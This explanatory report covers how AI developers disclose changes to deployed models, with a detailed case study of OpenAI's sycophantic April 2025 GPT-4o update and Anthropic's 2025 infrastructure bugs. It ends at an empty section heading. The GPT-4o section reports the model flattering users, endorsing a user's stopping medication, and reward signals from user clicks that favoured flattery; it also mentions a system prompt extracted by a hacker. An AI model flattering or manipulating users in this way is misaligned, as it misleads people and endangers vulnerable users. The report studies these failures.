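# How AI developers disclose changes to deployed models: release notes, system card addenda and postmortems

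## How a deployed AI model changes and how developers report it

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep changing them after launch. They retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its safeguards, send some requests to a different model and eventually withdraw old versions. The name users see often stays the same. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the developers' own documents, which range from one-sentence release notes to long safety reports.

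A deployed model is the whole system that answers a user. Its core is the weights, the numbers set in training that turn a prompt into a reply. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, tools such as web search, default settings, and often a router, which decides which model answers a request. A change to any of these parts can change the answer.

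In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to deployed models into three layers. The model layer covers the weights. The system layer includes the system prompt, classifiers, tools, routing and the amount of computing each answer may use. The surface layer is the product, where a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) can behave differently under the same model name. They observe that existing AI rules mostly concern the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

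### What can change after launch

Retraining changes a model's weights, but the model may keep its name. OpenAI kept the name GPT-5 Instant when it trained the model to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately and respond to them better, a change it announced in its *Model Release Notes* on October 3, 2025.

The system prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can change a model's manner without training it. OpenAI did this on January 22, 2026, when it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic also revises the system prompts in its Claude apps from time to time. These revisions do not apply to its API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, so the same Claude model can behave differently in the app and in a customer's software. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with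 web search turned off. Other chats use versions that do not appear in that document.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers blocked the model from answering almost every biology question and sent those questions to a less capable fallback model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the fallback model in the company's own testing. A user asking about a lab result would have noticed a large difference, but the model's name did not reflect the change.

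Developers also add and remove tools. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a feature for writing and coding, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking and moved its functions into the chat.

Changes to default reasoning effort are harder for users to see. Many current models work through a problem before they answer, and the developer sets how long they spend on it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The update also mistakenly lowered the "Extended" setting. OpenAI restored it on February 4, so users who had chosen that setting got less reasoning than before for more than three weeks.

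Routing changes affect which model answers a user. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's router was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. After the October retraining, it sent them to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had chosen automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. Usage limits can also trigger a switch. Since March 18, 2026, paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

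Removing a model from a product necessarily removes its name too, whereas every other change described so far happened under the same model name. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it in the API. Users may not have to do anything when a model is retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT a month later, existing conversations continued automatically with a newer model.

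Infrastructure faults can also change a deployed model's output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how, in 2025, three separate bugs intermittently lowered the quality of output from Claude, which Anthropic has to serve on three hardware platforms.

### Snapshots and aliases

Companies that build software on a model want it to behave consistently over time, so developers offer fixed versions called snapshots. A snapshot's identifier always refers to the same version. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot. In Anthropic's older naming scheme, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot with its date at the end, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

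A model name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped the date from names with its 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it has the same form as an older alias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version" and lists only one, `gpt-6-astra`, which also has no date.

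The model behind an alias can change quite often. OpenAI's *Changelog* for API customers records updates to `chat-latest` on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. OpenAI calls this name a snapshot, but it works as an alias for whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and the company recommends other models for production use. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name such as `gemini-flash-latest`. Its "stable" names are meant for production, but it promises only that these models "usually" don't change. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has the longest record of changes. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind the name `deepseek-chat` over nineteen months.

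Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the deployed model. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind an identifier stay constant, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text) can still change. The company tells customers who notice odd behaviour on a stable identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had weakened both models' understanding of images. The models' names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

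In the consumer apps, people choose among product names, which are tied even more loosely to particular models. When "GPT-6" arrived in ChatGPT's chat tab on October 7, 2026, paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, while the "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Nine days later, OpenAI made GPT-6 Pro respond faster and let it run several agents in parallel on one task, without changing its name.

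### How an update reaches users

Developers usually make a retrained version by training an existing model further, on example answers and with reward signals that favour some kinds of response over others. They then evaluate the resulting candidate offline, running it on fixed prompts or tasks before any user receives it. Experts talk to it, partly to catch faults that no test set covers, and safety tests measure how it handles dangerous or sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes roughly this sequence for ChatGPT, with a small trial on real users at the end.

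Developers need to test a new model on live traffic because offline evaluation cannot fully predict how it will handle real requests. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason for releasing models in steps. In a shadow deployment, the new model receives live requests, but its answers go only to a log. In a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version, and engineers compare its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest, who stay on the old one. For companies that change the prompts in their own applications, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and reverting immediately if results worsen.

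A rollback returns a deployed system to an earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses. Restoring the old weights may not be enough, because a model can also depend on particular data transformations or search indexes. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore treats the whole configuration as the thing to roll back.

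These methods come from ordinary software and fit AI models imperfectly. Research on canary releases uses engagement or system metrics to judge new versions, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, and little formal work covers models whose incoming data shift during the comparison. A live test of a chatbot can also catch only what the developer has chosen to measure, and a count of thumbs-up clicks, for example, doesn't measure whether the answers were true.

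Gradual release also makes a change harder to date. During an A/B test or a rollout, two people on the same plan may use different versions on the same day. GPT-6 launched in ChatGPT on paid plans first and began reaching free users the next day, while access in Enterprise workspaces depended on the administrator's settings.

Business customers can run their own checks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) note that hosted models change without explicit version changes. They propose that a company write down how the model is allowed to behave in its product, test it by category of risk, and block any update that fails to meet set standards. In an exploratory trial across several model versions, these targeted tests found regressions that did not show up in overall scores. A customer can block an update only if it controls when the change takes effect, and the developer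 decides when to point an alias to a new model or introduce a new classifier.

### The documents

Developers choose their own titles for these announcements, and different types of document can have similar titles. The reason a document was published is usually a better guide to its type than its title.

| Document | Trigger | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (some developers use "model card") | Launch of a major model | Researchers, regulators, business customers | Report the model's safety testing |
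| Addendum | A later change or new tests that the developer attaches to an existing card | The card's readers | Add test results or safeguards |
| Correction | An error in a published document | Anyone who relied on the original | Fix the error; the model does not change |
| Release note | A change to the product or the API | Users, or programmers who use the API | Announce the change, with a date |
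| Postmortem | A failure, often one that users noticed first | Affected users and customers | Explain what went wrong, why the developer missed it and what will change |
| Routing notice | A change in which model answers | Users of the affected product | Explain which model answers, and when |
| Retirement notice | A decision to withdraw a model | Customers who still use it | Give a final date and a replacement |

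An addendum to a system card adds new information about the model or its safeguards, while a correction fixes an error in how the developer described the model, which itself has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used its Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. A reader could easily mistake a corrected figure for a new test result and conclude that the model had become safer or more dangerous, when only the document had changed.

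A release note normally accompanies a change that the developer meant to make. A typical example is the four-sentence entry for October 30, 2026 in Anthropic's *Release notes*, which deprecates the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8, sets November 30 as the removal date, warns that requests for it will then return an error, and names Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. A postmortem explains an outcome that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* opens with a month of reports that Claude's responses had worsened for some users, traces them to three separate changes in its coding agent and related products, and then describes the fixes and what the company will do differently. Some disclosures are borderline cases, such as OpenAI's note on thinking time, in which the company admitted an unintended change, as it would in a postmortem, but did not explain how the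 mistake got through.

In retirement notices, deprecation is the notice period and retirement is the date the model stops being available. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises to email customers actively using a model when it announces the model's retirement, and it lists recommended replacements.

### Six questions

A reader who wants to judge an update from any of these documents needs to know six things:

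1. What changed?
2. When did it change?
3. For whom?
4. How did the developer test it?
5. What were the results?
6. What limits does the developer know of?

In the definition Abraham and Bucknall use for their scorecard of developers' disclosures, a silent update is a change in behaviour that no public document ties to a named version and a date. Asking who is affected matters because one name can cover several models, as "GPT-6" does. Testing and results need separate questions because a developer can describe a test at length without disclosing the score. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to explain known limitations even when it announces incremental updates to ChatGPT.

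Anthropic's post on Fable 5 does fairly well by this measure. The company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The post is dated, and the change applies to Fable 5 users across Anthropic's products. Anthropic gives the 85% figure for biology fallbacks and states that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable Opus 5, which rules out professional biology research. It reports results unevenly, giving a number for benign questions but saying only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use ones.

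In a one-sentence entry dated March 16, 2026, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant improves the model's follow-up tone and cuts teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The entry includes nothing about tests, results or limits.

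## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and OpenAI's account of it

OpenAI described its testing in far more detail for an update that went wrong. In late April 2025 the company changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users immediately complained that it flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, a short one on April 29 and a much longer one on May 2. In the longer post, OpenAI explains how it trained the update, which checks it ran, why they missed the problem, and why it launched the update although some of its testers had doubts.

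The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said the model went beyond compliments, also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The company treated this as a possible safety problem because of the effects on mental health and emotional reliance.

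### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The update reached ChatGPT but not the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). In its April 25 release note, OpenAI mentioned only "subtle changes" to how the model responds.

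Screenshots spread over the weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts one in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." At least one person who posted such an exchange had faked delusions to test the model. The screenshots are good evidence that the model could answer this way, but not of how often it did.

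OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which was much faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman said on April 29 that the rollback had finished overnight for free users and that paying users would follow later that day.

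The system prompt may have contributed to the flattery as well as helped to reduce it. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after it was changed. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The later one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" (post collected by Georgetown Law). OpenAI's two posts discuss the system prompt only as a way to reduce the flattery, so readers can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the new weights and how much from the system prompt that launched with them.

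### How OpenAI reviewed the update

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is mostly an apology with a list of planned fixes. OpenAI explained that it had wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post does not describe any tests.

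OpenAI's May 2 post fills much of that gap. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them into a single model and evaluates the result. The evaluation has several parts, and OpenAI gave them different weight when it decided to launch.

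| Check | What it examines | Role in the decision | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Proxy for how useful the model is | "Generally looked good" |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels in conversation | Advice | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Can block a launch | OpenAI gives no results |
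| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Severe dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and other new risks | Part of the safety review for models at the frontier or risky new products | OpenAI does not state whether it ran them |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Evidence that users benefit | Users seemed to like the model |

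OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a release, and these mostly concerned users who set out to do harm. A model can refuse to help such users and still tell an ordinary user that a terrible plan is brilliant. OpenAI was also extending its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases.

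OpenAI said it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the launch process. This is a strange omission, since OpenAI had already stated in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. OpenAI also had examples to work from. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public datasets for testing sycophancy.

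### The suspected cause

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals at once, in a stage called reinforcement learning. Some signals reward correct or safe answers, for example, and others reward answers that users like. The relative weights of these signals help determine how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its other changes included some meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

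The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A points out the flaw and scores 0.8 on the primary reward but only 0.5 on user feedback. Answer B praises the plan, and it scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.9 on user feedback. If feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight and the primary reward carries the rest, the totals are:

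- A: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- B: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

B, the flattering answer, scores higher when 0.6*w* is greater than 0.2, which happens when feedback has more than a third of the weight. Just above that threshold, the primary reward still has most of the weight and is still higher for A.

With the same numbers, two changes could each pass a separate test but fail together. Suppose feedback starts with a weight of 0.2 and each change raises it by 0.1. Either change alone brings the weight to 0.3, where A still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. Both together bring it to 0.4, where B scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its signals may interact in more complicated ways than addition.

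A gap of a few hundredths may look too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mathematically for models trained on human preferences. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised version of such training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely before training, and that β is 50:

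| Weight on feedback | A's total | B's total | Share of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 99% |

Moving a tenth of the weight from one signal to the other raises the share of flattering answers from about a quarter to almost nine in ten.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if and only if, among the original model's possible answers, those that agree have a higher average value of *e*^(*βr*) than those that correct the user. Here *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of training. When training is weak, comparing average rewards is enough. The effect almost disappears when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a model is most susceptible on questions where it often gives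 both kinds. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration.

This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but does not confirm it. Shapira and colleagues study agreement with false beliefs, which is narrower than the behaviour OpenAI described, and they note that public accounts like OpenAI's do not specify when the bias enters the reward. The most direct test would be to retrain the April model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and compare the two versions. OpenAI reported no such experiment, and it appropriately said only that the changes "may have played a part".

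Thumbs data seem a likely source of bias, because the person who clicks the button is usually the person who asked the question. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes him and suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' clicks, and that this model proved too easy to exploit. Lambert works on the same training methods, but he is inferring this from OpenAI's post. Memory is a less likely cause, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

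### Why the tests looked good and OpenAI launched anyway

Offline evaluations can miss sycophancy because they score other abilities, and a model that overpraises a user's essay may still solve equations and write working code. OpenAI's evaluations did cover personality and chat, but the company later judged that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch the sycophancy.

The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter more and do better in a test that counts clicks. Clicks alone therefore can't show whether the model had become more helpful or had only learned to get better ratings.

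Users' reactions to praise can also change over time. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline that week and got phrases such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever admit that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up click would have recorded only the first reaction. Some people also sincerely liked the new personality. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that some users found it creative or even inspiring, according to VentureBeat.

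The expert testers, who are experienced model designers, came closest to catching the fault. Some reported that the update "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, a decision its postmortem called "the wrong call".

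Lambert finds the mistake understandable. By Lambert's rough estimate, a company may look at hundreds of measurements before a release, and people whose job is to improve scores naturally trust the numbers over a hunch. That doesn't excuse a process in which the testers' doubts, the only warning anyone had, could not even delay the release for an investigation.

### The six questions

OpenAI answers two of the six questions well. It dates each step from rollout to rollback, and it describes the kinds of tests it ran and the kinds it lacked.

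OpenAI acknowledges that its list of changes is incomplete, and the list omits the wording of the system prompt. OpenAI also gave the faulty version no public name, so Lambert had to invent "GPT-4o-new" to discuss it. Anyone comparing the versions has the same difficulty.

The update went to users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it did not estimate how many had talked to the sycophantic version or how many had received the more dangerous kind of answer.

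OpenAI published almost none of the results. It gives no evaluation scores for the new model or the one it replaced. It says the A/B test covered "a small number" of users but gives no sample size, length or effect size, and it doesn't say how many expert testers objected. These omissions make the launch decision hard to judge. If users preferred the new model by only a percentage point, OpenAI overrode its experts for very little. A wide margin would make the decision easier to understand, but it would also strengthen the case against relying on user preference.

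OpenAI told users nothing about the update's known limits at launch. It later conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything and would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use.

In August 2025, a few months later, OpenAI published sycophancy scores for a different model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* listed reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. On a fixed set of prompts, where a lower score is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early A/B measurements, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. By then OpenAI could evidently measure the problem both offline and on live traffic. However, the comparison used the newest GPT-4o, so it does not include a score for the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

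### What The New York Times added

In November 2025, The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymous. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) broadly confirms OpenAI's sequence of events and adds several things the company had left out.

According to the investigation, engineers narrowed many candidate versions of GPT-4o down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then compared those in A/B tests. The winner was a version that employees called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI's postmortem had mentioned only "usage patterns". The investigation shows that one of these was the rate at which people came back, which had become an important measure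 for the product team by April. OpenAI therefore used user approval at least twice, first as a reward in training and then to choose among the finished candidates.

The report also describes a more specific warning than the one in the postmortem. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts might be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test finding. OpenAI did acknowledge earlier discussions of the risk. Even so, the postmortem gives the impression that staff felt only a vague unease, while some employees remember that the team had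 already identified the problem as sycophancy.

OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known inside the company as GG, and told the public that it was "more balanced". GG was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore left a milder form of sycophancy in the default model. OpenAI did not disclose this trade-off in either of its posts.

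Some users had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer. The reporters found nearly 50 such cases, in which nine people were hospitalised and three died. These cases make it important to know how sycophantic HH's replacement was, though they are poor evidence about HH itself, because it was live for less than a week and the investigation doesn't link the cases to particular versions.

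Neither Lambert's account nor the Times's reporting suggests that anyone set out to make the model flatter users. Lambert, writing two days after the postmortem, argued that the behaviour was a simple failure of training and evaluation, and that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories were not thinking about user retention at all. The Times's reporting complicates his account but does not refute it, since the researchers may well have ignored retention while the product team, which had a say in the launch, watched it closely. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because it indicates that ChatGPT is useful to them.

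### OpenAI's promises

In the short post, OpenAI said that it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight when it used feedback, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let users choose among several default personalities. The commitments of May 2 deal more directly with how it approves and announces updates. OpenAI promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
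- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- offer some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce updates to the models in ChatGPT proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain known limitations with every incremental update.

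The first of these commitments would have changed the outcome in April if OpenAI had applied it strictly, because it would have given the testers' unease formal standing. Outsiders cannot observe an internal approval meeting, but they can check the last commitment against the release notes, and OpenAI has kept it unevenly since. That commitment only requires OpenAI to describe limitations, so a future update could satisfy every item on the list without OpenAI publishing scores, sample sizes or its testers' objections.

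### How others received the account

Some critics of the first post praised the second. The software developer Simon Willison, who had called the first "relatively thin", was delighted with the longer account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Lambert expected people to cite it as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides to release a newly trained model. He also credited OpenAI for having a Model Spec, since without a written standard it would have been harder to say that the model had fallen short. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no sycophancy evaluations for the launch.

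The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the disclosure but criticised most of it. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz argues that a test for sycophancy fixes one known failure and that OpenAI needs a test for every behaviour in the Model Spec. Mowshowitz would also give the expert testers a veto over launches, and objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, objected to that practice more strongly, arguing that a model trained on user metrics will learn to manipulate users.

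The objection to thumbs data seems right about the danger, but a complete ban may go too far because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake. Shapira and colleagues instead suggest penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was. That would require a developer to measure agreement, which OpenAI's launch process did not do in April.

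Others doubted that a new test would solve the problem. Adler asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what a sycophancy test would have revealed if OpenAI had run one, and whether the fix had worked. He also told Goldman that training a model against sycophancy might only teach it to avoid flattery when it would be obvious. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, wrote on X that people noticed GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. If that is correct, a later update could be sycophantic in subtler ways and might never draw the public complaints that exposed this one.

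The lack of evidence also drew criticism. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the post was better than nothing but too thin to show whether OpenAI had made a routine deployment error or had a much deeper problem. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, asked when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model". Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law observed in a brief that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law asked how the update had scored on internal benchmarks, what threshold it had to meet and who had approved it. It also asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received the harmful answers, since a blog post would reach few of them.

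Georgetown Law also links the failure to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to reports that the company had cut safety testing time. The link is possible, but the brief offers no direct evidence for it. More time with the same tests would not have helped much, because none of them measured sycophancy.

On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for internal records on model sycophancy and user retention, along with child safety, health data and advertising, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

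## Postmortems at Anthropic and xAI

Software companies wrote postmortems about crashed services long before OpenAI wrote one about flattery. A useful standard for judging them is Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a guide that sets a bad postmortem beside a good one about the same incident, in which maintenance software wiped the disks of thousands of servers. A good postmortem has five parts:

- **Timeline.** Google's *Example Postmortem*, about an imaginary failure of a Shakespeare search engine, has entries only minutes apart.
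- **Impact, in numbers.** The imaginary failure lasted 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries. Google prefers a well-informed estimate to no figure at all.
- **Root cause and trigger.** The root cause is the underlying flaw, and the trigger is the event that exposed it. In the example, a surge of traffic exposed a flaw in the search software.
- **Detection.** The company explains how it noticed the fault and, if it noticed late, why its checks failed.
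- **Corrective actions that someone can check.** Google gives each action an owner, a tracking number and an end state that anyone can verify, such as an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines is offline. It rejects "Improve" and "Make better" as too vague to measure.

Google also values speed. Its good postmortem circulated less than a week after the incident closed, while its bad one circulated four months after. When a similar incident happened three years later, the actions from the first postmortem greatly reduced the damage.

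Problems are harder for AI developers to detect. In Google's example, monitoring software picked up a spike in error messages and alerted an engineer. A chatbot that starts giving worse answers produces no error message, so its developer has to notice the decline before looking for a cause.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. The best-documented bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

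About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The figure is so high partly because heavy users send many messages, any of which could be misrouted. If each message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

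Another bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers running Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made Claude produce very improbable text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic rolled the configuration back on September 2.

The remaining bug was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text and choosing among the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely pieces, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results. A December 2024 workaround for a related fault had unintentionally hidden the bug. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools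 could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The impact figures are the best of any case here, but they cover only the routing bug. For the other two bugs, Anthropic gives the dates and affected models but does not estimate how many answers were bad.

Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two.

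The corrective actions are weaker. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems and faster debugging tools, but set no targets or deadlines. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are automatic checks for individual pieces of code. Anthropic did report one specific addition, a test that looks for unexpected characters in Claude's output.

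Anthropic disclosed problems before it published the postmortem. In late August it reported that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers for 56.5 hours, as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) contains further notices from September 9 and 12. In the September 9 notice, Anthropic said the routing bug was resolved and had ended on September 4. According to the postmortem, Anthropic only began deploying the fix on September 4 and finished on its own platform by September 16. Users who relied on the notice to decide which results to distrust would have chosen too early a cutoff date.

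### Claude Code in March and April 2026

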